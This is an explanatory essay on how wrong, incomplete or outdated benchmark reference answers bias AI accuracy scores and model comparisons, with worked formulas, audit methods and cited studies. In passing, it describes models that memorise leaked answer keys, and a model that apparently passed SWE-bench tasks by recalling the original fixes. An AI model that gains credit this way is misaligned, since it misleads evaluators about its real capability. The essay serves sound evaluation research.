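# How defects in benchmark reference answers distort measured model accuracy and comparisons between conditions

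## What reference answers are and how they go wrong

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers that researchers use to measure how often an AI model answers correctly. A program puts each question to the model, compares the output with the stored answer, and reports the percentage that match. The method costs little and anyone can repeat it, so many claims about what models can do rest on it. But the score is reliable only if the stored answers are correct, and some of them aren't. On those questions, the program marks correct answers wrong and gives credit to a model that makes the same mistake as the answer key. How much harm this does depends on how common the faulty answers are, which questions have them, and whether the claim is about a single score or the difference between two.

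### From an output to a score

Each item in a benchmark consists of a question, its reference answer (also called the gold answer, key or label), and any context the model receives with the question. In an invented example, the context is a museum's notice: "Open Tuesday to Sunday, 10:00 to 17:30. Last entry 45 minutes before closing." The question is "What is the latest time a visitor can enter?" and the reference answer is "16:45".

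Suppose the reference answer is "16:45" and a model answers "4:45 pm". The scorer, the procedure that compares outputs with references, determines whether the answer counts as correct. Exact match, the simplest kind, compares the two strings character by character and marks this answer wrong. A keyword rule searches the output for "16:45" and also marks it wrong. A numeric scorer converts both answers to numbers and allows some tolerance, so it would accept this answer if it were programmed to handle twelve-hour times. Many recent benchmarks use another language model as a judge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a 2,500-question test of expert knowledge, uses OpenAI's o3-mini so that a decimal and the equivalent fraction count as the same answer.

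Suppose the benchmark has 200 items and the model's output matches the reference on 150, so its measured accuracy is 75%. Forty items concern times and dates, and the model matches the reference on 24 of those, for a category score of 60%. The museum item is worth 0.5 percentage points of the overall score and 2.5 percentage points of the category score.

Researchers usually run the same items under two or more conditions and compare the results. For instance, they may test a model with and without the museum's notice in the prompt, and treat the difference in accuracy as the value of having the notice. The conditions can also be two models, or two ways of prompting one model.

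Suppose the person who wrote the item misread the notice and stored "16:30". Under the same scoring procedure, a model that answers 16:45 gets no mark, and a model that makes the same mistake as the writer gets one. Measured accuracy is still the share of outputs that match the stored answers, but people wanted to know true accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. On this item, measured accuracy is too low for the first model and too high for the second.

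### The kinds of defect

A defect is any fault, in the reference answer or its question, that makes the answer an unreliable standard. The defect rate is the share of items with a defect, in a whole benchmark or in one category. Most of the examples below come from *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the faults in benchmarks built on knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between people, places and things). The plant question comes from *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), which deals with questions about pictures.

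| Defect | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Stored answer: 2005 | A year cannot answer a "where" question |
| Incomplete answer | A question asking for an American actress known for a film she starred in. Stored answer: Lindsay Lohan | Barbra Streisand and Angelina Jolie fit equally well |
| Outdated answer | "Who is the president of Peru now?" Stored answer: Ollanta Humala | He left office in 2016 |
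| Ambiguous question, one reading keyed | "How big can this plant become?" | The answer could be a height or a diameter |
| Unanswerable from its context | The museum question, with the sentence about last entry missing from the notice | The model can only guess at 16:45 |

Incomplete, wrong and outdated reference answers distort scores in different ways. If the reference answer is incomplete, a grader may mark good outputs wrong but will never mark a bad output correct because of it. If it is wrong, the grader may do both. An outdated answer can favour one condition over another. For example, a model with web search will probably name Peru's current president and be marked wrong, while the same model without search may rely on older training data and match the outdated answer, which makes search look harmful on that question.

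Whether an item is answerable can depend on what the experimenter puts in the prompt. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which make sense only to a reader who knows the article's title. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) left titles out of its inputs and lists a missing title as one cause of error in its experiments. The same item would be answerable if the prompt included the title.

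There is no agreed scheme for classifying these defects. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) uses two categories, mislabelled solutions and poorly written questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use nineteen in *HLE-Verified*, a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam. Ten of these cover faults in the written solution that accompanies each answer, which don't affect the score under normal scoring because the scorer reads only the question and the final answer. Zhai and colleagues also apply two validity tests, which are more useful here. A problem is valid if the information it contains, together with the field's standard conventions, is enough to determine a unique or properly qualified solution. An answer is valid if it is correct for the problem as stated, including its units and format.

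### A bad reference or a bad scorer

A correct answer can also be marked wrong even when the reference answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues give the question "What is the Australian dollar called?", for which the stored answer is "AUD". Exact match marks the reply "Australian dollar" wrong. The score alone doesn't distinguish this error from one caused by an incorrect reference answer.

The remedies differ, though. A more flexible scorer will accept "4:45 pm" when the reference is "16:45". But if the reference is wrongly "16:30", a scorer that works as intended will reject the correct answer, "16:45", and a more reliable scorer will do so more consistently. The same is true of model judges. Phan and colleagues told theirs not to attempt the problem or argue for any answer other than the stored one, and to report only whether the response matches it. That is sensible, because a judge that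 solved problems itself would add its own errors to the score, but it also means that every defect in the reference answers passes into the score uncorrected.

Some errors could be blamed on either the scorer or the reference. One could repair the Australian item, for example, by loosening the scorer or by adding a second accepted answer to the key. A workable test is whether a competent person, shown only the question, the reference and the output, would call the two answers the same. If so, the scorer is at fault. If the person would have to look up which answer is right, the reference is at fault.

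### Where defects come from

Many reference answers are written in a hurry. WebQSP, the source of the Murray and Peru questions, descends from a set whose makers collected questions from Google's search suggestions and paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to answer them. Contributors to expert benchmarks are paid more and asked to do more, but checking their work thoroughly is also slow. Phan and colleagues recruited reviewers with graduate degrees and estimated that each question would take three to five minutes to review. They did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Verifying the solution to a research-level problem usually takes longer, so reviewers mostly checked that a question had the right form and a plausible answer. The organisers acknowledged this limitation and, after release, invited the public to report errors.

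Other reference answers come from software. A language model may extract facts from a document, and a script then computes the answer from them. MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation questions, used this method for part of its labelling. The model may extract the wrong figure, and because it is usually older than the models being tested, the reference answers can be less accurate than the outputs they are used to grade. The script may also have a bug. For example, if a script for museum questions ignored the rule about last entry and returned the closing time, it would store a wrong answer for every museum in the set. Human errors tend to be scattered across a benchmark, but a bug affects all the items of one type, which is one reason a category score can be far less trustworthy than the overall score.

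Templates have a similar effect on questions. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* traces the plant question and others like it to automatic generation that drops a qualifier when turning a database entry into a question. The missing qualifier is presumably what the figure measured.

Mechanical labelling rules also go wrong, by checking a proxy for what matters. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found labels that favoured a response for meeting a surface constraint when the other response served the request better. They also found incorrect labels from older automatic judges. In one item on business etiquette in Japan, the response labelled better states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Land and Bikel attribute that label to a judge's bias towards long answers.

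Finally, writing good questions is expensive, so new benchmarks often start from old ones. CWQ, for example, is a set of more complex questions built from WebQSP. Land and Bikel found old mistakes reappearing in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants of one item. Reference answers can also become outdated. WebQSP is based on Freebase, a public database that has been out of service since 2016, and the correct answer to a question containing the word "now" can change over time.

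### Selecting the questions that models fail

When models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, researchers often build the next one from questions that models still get wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent example, Phan and colleagues required each question to be tested on several leading models before submission. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model answered correctly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human review.

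This filter also counts a model as failing when the answer key is wrong. An easy question with a mistaken answer therefore gets through just as a hard question with a correct answer does, and it probably takes the contributor less effort to write.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys. The filter model answers 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, which leaves 95, and matches the wrong key on 2 of the other 50, which leaves 48. Of the 143 remaining questions, 34% have a wrong key, up from 5%. If a better model answered 98% of the sound questions correctly, only 19 of them would remain alongside the same 48, and the share would be 72%. A stronger filter model therefore leaves a higher proportion of wrong keys, unless somebody checks the remaining questions.

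*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives the general relation as θ = πc/f, where π is the share of all candidates that are wrongly labelled, c is the share of those wrongly labelled candidates that survive the filter, f is the share of all candidates that survive, and θ is the share of survivors that are wrongly labelled. In the first example, θ is 0.05 × 0.96 / 0.143, or 0.34. θ exceeds π whenever wrongly labelled candidates survive more often than candidates in general (c > f).

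Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a set of photographs. Two groups of researchers have had people relabel these photographs, so one can count the errors a filter lets through. Across all 50,000 validation images, 11.1% of labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% of those with a settled annotation had wrong labels. By the formula, roughly a fifth of the wrong labels and fewer than 2% of the right ones survived the filter.

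The nearest evidence on question answering is weaker than the evidence on photographs. Guo ran six models on VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each, and called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of the sampled questions and 66% of those that all six models failed. But people can disagree about an answer that is correct. An older result from text is similar and has the same limitation. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering with stronger models selected examples on which human annotators agreed less.

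Questions written to fool a model do not always have more disputed answers. Guo expected more disputed answers in AdVQA, a dataset of such questions, than in VQA v2, but found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%). This may be because AdVQA's creators removed questions that annotators judged invalid, although Guo offered that explanation only after seeing the numbers.

Some benchmark builders now plan for this problem. In *SABRE*, a pipeline for generating hard picture questions, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) discard every question that a filter model answers correctly. They then send all the remaining questions to a human reviewer, because the filter measures difficulty but not validity. Milder selection carries the same risk. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a method that removes easy questions from existing benchmarks, and warns that the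 share of annotation errors may rise in what remains. The method's developers also tried to remove the wrong answers, but without satisfactory results.

### Scores that feed decisions

Some uses of a benchmark depend on models' absolute scores, so defects can matter even if they lower every model's score about equally and leave the ranking unchanged. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI states that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. It adds that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

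OpenAI was writing about programming tasks, which are graded by software tests instead of reference answers, but the same two kinds of error occur. Tests that are too strict fail correct programs, and tests that check too little pass incomplete ones. When a benchmark measures a dangerous capability, marking correct answers wrong is the more worrying error, because a model that has the capability can score below the threshold at which the developer would have added safeguards. Marking wrong answers correct is more harmful when users rely on the skill being tested, such as getting a drug dose right.

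## What a given share of defects does to a score and to a gap

How much defective reference answers change a score depends on how many there are and on how the model answers those items. Let e be the defect rate and g the model's accuracy on the sound items. On the defective items, let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct and m the share that match the reference answer. When the reference answers are wrong, m is the wrong-reference match rate, which is how often the model gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

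### The error in a single score

Sound items make up a share 1 − e of the benchmark, and the model earns credit on a fraction g of them. On the defective items it earns credit whenever it matches the key, which happens at rate m. So

measured accuracy = (1 − e)g + em

True accuracy differs only in the second term, because on defective items the model ought to earn credit at rate b:

true accuracy = (1 − e)g + eb

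Subtracting one from the other leaves

measured − true = e(m − b)

Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong (e = 0.10). A model answers 90% of items correctly, whether the reference is right or wrong (g = b = 0.90), and gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 2% of the defective items (m = 0.02). Its measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.02, or 81.2%. This is 8.8 points below its true accuracy of 90%, a difference equal to 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.02).

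An output cannot be correct and also match a wrong reference, so b and m add up to at most 1 and the error lies between −e and +e. The error is positive only if the model matches the wrong references more often than it answers those items correctly. If the references are incomplete rather than wrong, m cannot exceed b, so the score is never too high.

A score can be nearly right even when many individual answers are marked wrongly. Guo re-scored image classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that an older model had failed to classify, and accepted only the classes that annotators had found in each picture. The best model's accuracy rose by just one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit on 26% of its original errors but lost credit on 13% of its original successes, and these changes nearly balanced. Guo also tried a more lenient repair, on a slightly larger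 set of the pictures, which kept the original labels and added the annotators' classes. That raised the same model's accuracy by 8 points, because it restored credit the model deserved without removing credit it didn't deserve. Repairing an answer key only by adding accepted answers is likely to make scores overshoot in this way.

A perfect model has g = b = 1. If the defective references are all wrong outright, it also has m = 0 and scores 1 − e, which is 90% when a tenth of the references are wrong. A model can score above that ceiling only by matching some of the wrong references. To reach 93%, it would have to match at least 30% of them, since the sound items contribute at most 90 percentage points. A score above the estimated ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect that the model has seen the reference answers, though the estimate of e may be too high. The ceiling is a little higher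 if some references are only incomplete, because a perfect model will match some of those by luck.

When a model's true accuracy is close to 100%, most of its apparent failures are correct answers. With e = 0.10 again, m = 0 and b = g, 13% of the outputs that the scorer rejects are correct for a model with a true accuracy of 60%. The share rises to 47% at a true accuracy of 90% and to 91% at 99%. Someone reading a strong model's failures to learn what it can't do would then be reading mostly bad items. On ImageNet-Hard, 51% of the best model's original errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer.

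### The gap between two conditions

Now give each condition its own g and m. Both conditions face the same items, so e is common to them, and

measured gap = (1 − e)(g₁ − g₂) + e(m₁ − m₂)

If the two conditions match wrong references equally often, the second term is zero and the gap is multiplied by 1 − e. With a tenth of the references wrong, a model that is ten points better on every kind of item appears nine points better. This distortion is mild and does not change which condition scores higher.

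Defects distort ratios of error rates more than differences between them. Suppose a new method cuts a model's error rate from 10% to 5%. With e = 0.10 and m = 0, the measured error rates are 19% and 14.5%, so a halving looks like a cut of about a quarter. Medical statisticians know this effect from diagnostic tests, which they often have to judge against an imperfect reference test. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated pairs of tests under such a reference. Estimates of the difference between two tests usually had little bias, but odds ratios were more biased, even when the tests' errors were independent of the reference's errors.

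The order of two conditions reverses when the weaker one matches wrong references so much more often that the second term outweighs the first:

e(m₂ − m₁) > (1 − e)(g₁ − g₂)

With e = 0.10 and a true lead of two points on every kind of item, the right-hand side is 0.018, so m₂ must exceed m₁ by more than 18 points. For example, if the better model repeats the key's mistake on 2% of the defective items, the weaker one must do so on more than 20%. The table gives this threshold in percentage points for other defect rates and leads.

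| Defect rate | 1-point lead | 2-point lead | 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 98 | cannot reverse |
| 5% | 19 | 38 | 95 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 11.7 |

Whether a difference of 18 points is large depends on the kind of mistakes in the key. Models will almost never match a reference that is wrong because of a random typing error. But if the reference repeats a popular misconception, a weak model may match it often and a strong one rarely, which makes an 18-point difference quite plausible.

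Someone who knows e but not m can still limit how much the defects could distort a gap. Since m₁ − m₂ cannot exceed 1, a measured lead larger than e means that the leader is better on the sound items. A measured lead larger than 2e means that it is better on the whole benchmark, however it does on the defective items. With 5% of the keys wrong, those thresholds are 5 and 10 points, ignoring chance variation in which items the benchmark contains. Adjacent models on a leaderboard are often closer than that, and then their ranking depends on an assumption about m.

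### Yes/no and multiple-choice questions

On a yes/no question there is only one way to be wrong, so if the key is wrong, every incorrect output matches it and m = 1 − b. If the defects also fall on items at random, b = g, and measured accuracy becomes

(1 − e)g + e(1 − g) = e + (1 − 2e)g

The measured gap is now the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, so with e = 0.10 a ten-point lead shrinks to eight points. The extra loss occurs because the weaker model makes more mistakes and so gets more undeserved credit. At e = 0.5 every model scores 50%, and above that the better model scores lower. A whole benchmark is unlikely to stay that defective for long, but a single category could reach that level if a script inverted a rule.

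With k options, and with wrong answers spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones, the factor is 1 − ek/(k − 1). For four options and e = 0.10 it is 0.867, between 0.8 for yes/no questions and 0.9 for open ones. In practice, wrong answers cluster on the most tempting option, and a key-writer who makes a mistake has probably chosen the same one, so the real factor may be lower.

Two equally accurate models can also get different scores on yes/no questions if most errors in the answer key are in one direction. Suppose the key lists "yes" for 50 of 100 questions, and ten of those should be "no". Two models each answer 94 questions correctly, but the first errs only by saying "yes" and the second only by saying "no". If the first model's six mistakes are spread evenly over the 60 questions whose true answer is "no", one of them falls on a miskeyed question and is marked correct. The first model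 therefore scores 86 and the second 84. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a yes/no benchmark about objects in pictures that had lopsided label errors. Most models kept roughly the same rank under the new labels, though a few dropped to the bottom.

### One badly keyed category

Suppose the script that ignores last-entry rules labels a benchmark of 2,000 questions about visitor attractions. Fifty of them ask for the latest time of entry, and a last-entry rule applies to 20 of those, so the stored closing time is wrong. The defect rate is 40% among the latest-entry questions and 1% overall.

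Model A answers 18 of the 20 miskeyed questions correctly and never gives the closing time. Model B fails to apply the last-entry rule on 12 and answers the other 8 correctly. On the remaining 30 entry-time questions, each model answers 27 correctly. On the other 1,950 questions, A answers 1,560 correctly and B answers 1,521.

| | A, true | A, measured | B, true | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
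| Entry-time questions (50) | 90% | 54% | 70% | 78% |
| All questions (2,000) | 80.3% | 79.4% | 77.8% | 78.0% |

Both totals change by less than a point, and A still leads overall. But in the category, A's 20-point lead becomes a 24-point lead for B. A developer choosing a model for a ticket office would look at that row and pick the wrong model.

### Paired tests

When two conditions are tested on the same items, the usual significance test is McNemar's. It uses only the items on which one condition succeeds and the other fails. If the first condition alone succeeds on n₁ items and the second alone succeeds on n₂, the statistic is (n₁ − n₂)²/(n₁ + n₂), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

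A defect therefore matters only if it changes n₁ or n₂. If both conditions answer a miskeyed item correctly, the scorer rejects both answers and the item stays out of the test, as it should. If only the first condition is correct and the second gives an unrelated wrong answer, the scorer again rejects both, and a real difference disappears. If the first is correct and the second gives the key's wrong answer, the item moves from n₁ to n₂, which changes the difference between them by two. If both are wrong but one matches the key, the scorer records a difference where there was none.

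Suppose that on 400 items, only the first condition is right on 40 and only the second is right on 20. McNemar's statistic is then 6.67 (p = 0.01). If a random tenth of the items have defective reference answers that neither condition ever matches, the counts fall to about 36 and 18, and the statistic to 6.0 (p = 0.014). The evidence is slightly weaker, but the conclusion is the same. Now suppose instead that only ten items (2.5%) are defective, but all ten are among the 40 that only the first condition got right, and the second condition matches the incorrect reference answer on six of them. The counts become 30 and 26, the statistic falls to 0.29 (p = 0.59), and the test no longer detects a difference.

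A better version of the McNemar test doesn't help with this. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions and finds the exact conditional one too cautious, with a false-positive rate barely above 3% where the nominal rate is 5%, but every version allows only for chance in the sampling of items. A larger benchmark doesn't help either. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains that a systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study. With ten times as many items and the same pattern of defects, a wrong conclusion would only have a smaller p-value.

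Checking the references only on items where the two conditions score differently takes less work and catches false differences. However, it misses real differences on items where a wrong reference caused both conditions to be marked incorrect.

### Whether the errors cancel in a comparison

The measured gap equals the true gap only if m − b is the same under both conditions. This is unlikely, because a better model will usually have a higher b. People who defend an imperfect benchmark often argue that its errors cancel in a comparison because every model faces the same key, but a shared key does not make m − b equal. A weaker assumption is enough to preserve the order, namely that the two conditions match wrong references about equally often and that whichever is better on sound items is also better on defective ones.

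Epidemiologists call a measurement error non-differential if it is equally likely in the groups they compare, and differential if it is not. According to *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for assessing bias in studies of workplace hazards, non-differential error biases a single rate, but in a comparison it nearly always pulls the result towards zero. Differential error can bias a comparison in either direction. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulates a test that detects 97.5% of infections in one group and 92.5% in the other. Swapping the two groups reverses the bias. The cancellation argument assumes that a benchmark's errors are non-differential. Using the same answer key for every model doesn't guarantee this, because the models do not all make the same mistakes.

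Errors in a reference sometimes shift two scores by similar amounts and barely change the gap between them. Menten and Lesaffre evaluated two field tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. When they treated microscopy as a perfect reference, the tests' estimated specificities (the share of healthy people who test negative) were 78.3% and 81.5%. When they allowed for errors in the microscopy, the estimates were 91.0% and 94.1%. Both rose by about 13 points, while the difference between the tests went from 3.2 points to 3.1.

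*BigO(Bench)* (2025) tests the argument directly on language models. In this benchmark, models state how a program's running time and memory use grow with input size. Software derives the labels by running the programs, and human annotators agree with 84% of the time labels and 82% of the memory labels. The developers corrupted about 15% of the labels to see whether the ranking would change. When they replaced time labels at random, every model lost between 13.7% and 14.3% of its score, and none of the 45 pairs of models changed places. This is close to the formula's result for a small m, where every model loses a fraction e of its score.

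One of the six corruptions, in which the developers shifted memory labels one step towards slower growth, had a different result from the other five. Eleven of the twelve models lost up to 6.7% of their score, but Llama 4 Scout gained 5%, and 9 of the 66 pairs of models swapped rank. Llama 4 Scout tends to underestimate memory use, and 59.7% of its wrong answers were exactly one step below the original label, against 41% to 53% for the other models. The corruption therefore made its most common mistake the keyed answer. Models in the middle of the ranking already had close scores, so some of the swaps mean little. I still expect real answer keys to resemble this case more than the random corruption, because people and scripts tend to err in consistent directions.

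In Menten and Lesaffre's simulations, cancellation failed badly only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other test's did not. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects half of all cases and a new test truly detects 80%. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their results on sick patients have a correlation of 0.4, it is 96%. Two equally good tests, one correlated with the reference and one not, would therefore differ by 16 points in measured sensitivity.

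In AI benchmarks, a shared data source can create that kind of correlation. If a language model extracted the reference answers, closely related models will probably misread the same documents in the same way. Outdated reference answers favour a system that relies on equally old sources, as with the question about Peru's president.

Memorising a leaked key has a similar effect. A model that has memorised a fifth of the key reproduces a fifth of the wrong references along with a fifth of the correct ones. If it would otherwise match 2% of the wrong references, it now matches 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 21.6%. This 19.6-point increase is enough to reverse a two-point deficit at e = 0.10, even without counting what the model gains on sound items.

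A model can also learn a dataset's labelling mistakes without memorising any test item. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. For ImageNet, they compared 34 published classifiers on the original and the corrected labels. The ranking hardly changed over the whole test set, but it almost reversed on the corrected items alone, where NASNet-large fell from first place to 29th and ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

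Northcutt and colleagues then asked how common mislabelled items would have to be to change which model is more accurate on corrected labels. If N is the share of originally mislabelled items, accuracy on corrected labels is (1 − N)g + Nb, the same weighted average as before. They raised N by removing correctly labelled items at random. At the actual 2.9%, ResNet-50 is more accurate than ResNet-18. Above about 9%, ResNet-18 is more accurate, although larger models still score higher on the original labels.

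They suggest that larger models learn the systematic labelling errors in their training data and reproduce them on the test set, but they did not isolate the cause. Selection may account for part of the result. Their software used ResNet-50's predictions to find suspect images, and an image joined the corrected set only if human reviewers preferred the software's proposed label. This favours ResNet-50, and perhaps its close relatives, and the two ResNets did finish first and second. *BigO(Bench)* also notes that none of the models in that study had trained on the test labels, whereas language models that learn from the open web may have seen a public benchmark's labels.

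The assumption also fails when a model favours one style of answer or when defects are spread unevenly across categories, as in the examples above of the yes-leaning model and the entry-time questions. Zhai and colleagues warn that flawed items concentrated in certain domains or patterns of reasoning can favour some model families.

### Correcting for known error rates

Anyone who knows the error rates can calculate the true score from the measured one. For open questions with random defects and a tiny m, dividing the measured score by 1 − e is enough. In the first example, 81.2% divided by 0.90 gives 90.2%, close to the true 90%.

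The general method is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on disease screening. Let θ be true accuracy and p measured accuracy. Let α be the chance that the scorer accepts a correct output (its sensitivity) and β the chance that it rejects an incorrect one (its specificity). Credit comes from correct outputs that the scorer accepts and incorrect ones that it fails to reject, so

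p = αθ + (1 − β)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + β − 1) / (α + β − 1)

In the first example, the scorer accepts 90% of correct outputs. Incorrect outputs make up 10% of all outputs, and those that earn credit make up 0.2% of all outputs, so the scorer rejects 98% of incorrect outputs. The estimated accuracy is (0.812 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.90, which matches the true accuracy.

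Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that the method fails if the scorer accepts incorrect outputs as readily as correct ones, as on the yes/no benchmark with half its keys wrong. The denominator is then zero and the measured score carries no information. Otherwise, the correction is only as good as the estimates of α and β. In their worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from just 32 people. A correction based on an audit of a few dozen benchmark items could easily be as imprecise.

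For comparisons, Edwards and colleagues apply the correction within each group, using that group's own α and β, unless there is reason to think the error is non-differential. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied the estimator to benchmarks scored by a language model. A convenient shortcut there is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both judges graded Gemma's answers much less reliably than Qwen's. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened those false deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Using separate rates for each model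 avoided a confidently wrong result, but the intervals were too wide to be useful.

The algebra is the same when the errors come from a defective answer key instead of the judges. The chance that an incorrect output earns credit depends on m, which differs between models, so one model's α and β may not suit another. Medical statisticians also have formulas for when the reference itself contains errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two of them, and *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives others. All of these formulas require the reference's error rates as inputs, and for a benchmark, somebody has to find those rates by checking the references.

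## How an audit arrives at an error rate

In an audit, reviewers check some or all of a benchmark's items and report the percentage they judge defective. Two careful audits of the same benchmark can produce very different percentages, depending on which items the auditors chose, whether the reviewers could see the stored answers, how the auditors combined several verdicts on one item, and what they counted as a defect.

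### Random samples

Suppose auditors draw 100 items at random and find 10 defects. Their best estimate of the defect rate is 10%, but another 100 items might have contained 6 defects or 15. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Wilson's method, a common choice for percentages, calculates it from the observed share p, the sample size n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

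[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.10 and n = 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. With 40 defects in 400 items, it runs from 7.4% to 13.3%, so halving the interval's width takes about four times as many items. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives similar results in large samples but is unreliable when defects are rare. If the auditors find no defects in 100 items, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's goes up to 3.7%. Both formulas account only for chance in the choice of items, not for reviewers' mistakes.

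Large samples take a lot of expert time. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) calculated how many expert reviews were needed to estimate the error rate in 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to within two percentage points. The textbook formula requires 1,481 reviews, and a stricter bound that avoids its approximation requires 4,154. Their own method needed a median of 603, because it directs most reviews to large groups of records whose error rate is still uncertain. It also lets auditors stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, whereas doing so with an ordinary interval makes the stated confidence level wrong.

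### Sampling by question type

A random sample can easily miss a small category with many wrong keys. In the invented benchmark of 2,000 questions about visitor attractions, 20 of the 50 latest-entry questions had wrong keys and all the other keys were correct. A random sample of 100 questions would include two or three latest-entry questions on average. There is a 36% chance that it would include none of the 20 defective ones, in which case the auditors would find no wrong keys.

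Stratified sampling reduces this risk. The auditors divide the items into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. Suppose they check 25 latest-entry questions and find 10 defects, then check 75 other questions and find none. The sample again contains 10 defects in 100 items, but latest-entry questions make up a quarter of the sample and only 2.5% of the benchmark. The auditors must therefore weight each group's defect rate by its share of the benchmark, which gives an estimated rate of 0.025 × 40% + 0.975 × 0% = 1%.

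The estimate can be valid even if the groups are poorly chosen. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups model outputs by the model's stated confidence, which is often unreliable. It explains that the estimate is valid because outputs are sampled randomly within each group and the groups are weighted correctly. Better groups only make the estimate more precise.

Weighting can matter even when there are few errors. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to trigger a known software flaw. They then re-examined a stratified sample of 90 of their 1,400 audit labels and found two wrong, an error rate of 2.2% in the sample but 0.85% after weighting.

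Error rates for single categories remain uncertain unless the auditors check many items in each. In an audit of ten items from each of ten categories, finding one defect in a category gives an interval of 2% to 40% for its error rate, and finding four gives 17% to 69%. The difference between one defect and four could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30 by Fisher's exact test).

### Targeted audits

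Auditors who are short of time often go straight to the items that look suspicious. They find more defects per hour this way, but the resulting error rate applies only to the items they chose.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In each one, a model must fix a reported problem in an open-source program. The model's code must pass hidden tests, which mostly come from the change that originally fixed the problem. These tests serve as the reference answers.

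OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found material issues in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8%, they checked for functions missing from the task description. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

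The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If the engineers were right, at least that share of the benchmark is defective, which is more than the research group Epoch AI had estimated. Its earlier estimate was 5% to 10%, based partly on the fact that three annotators had screened every task. The audit sets no useful upper limit, because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. If all of them were defective, the rate would be 89%. That is very unlikely, but the audit itself provides no evidence against it.

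The 362 tasks that o3 solved may still be defective, because a task whose tests check too little is easy to pass, and a model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced the parameter.

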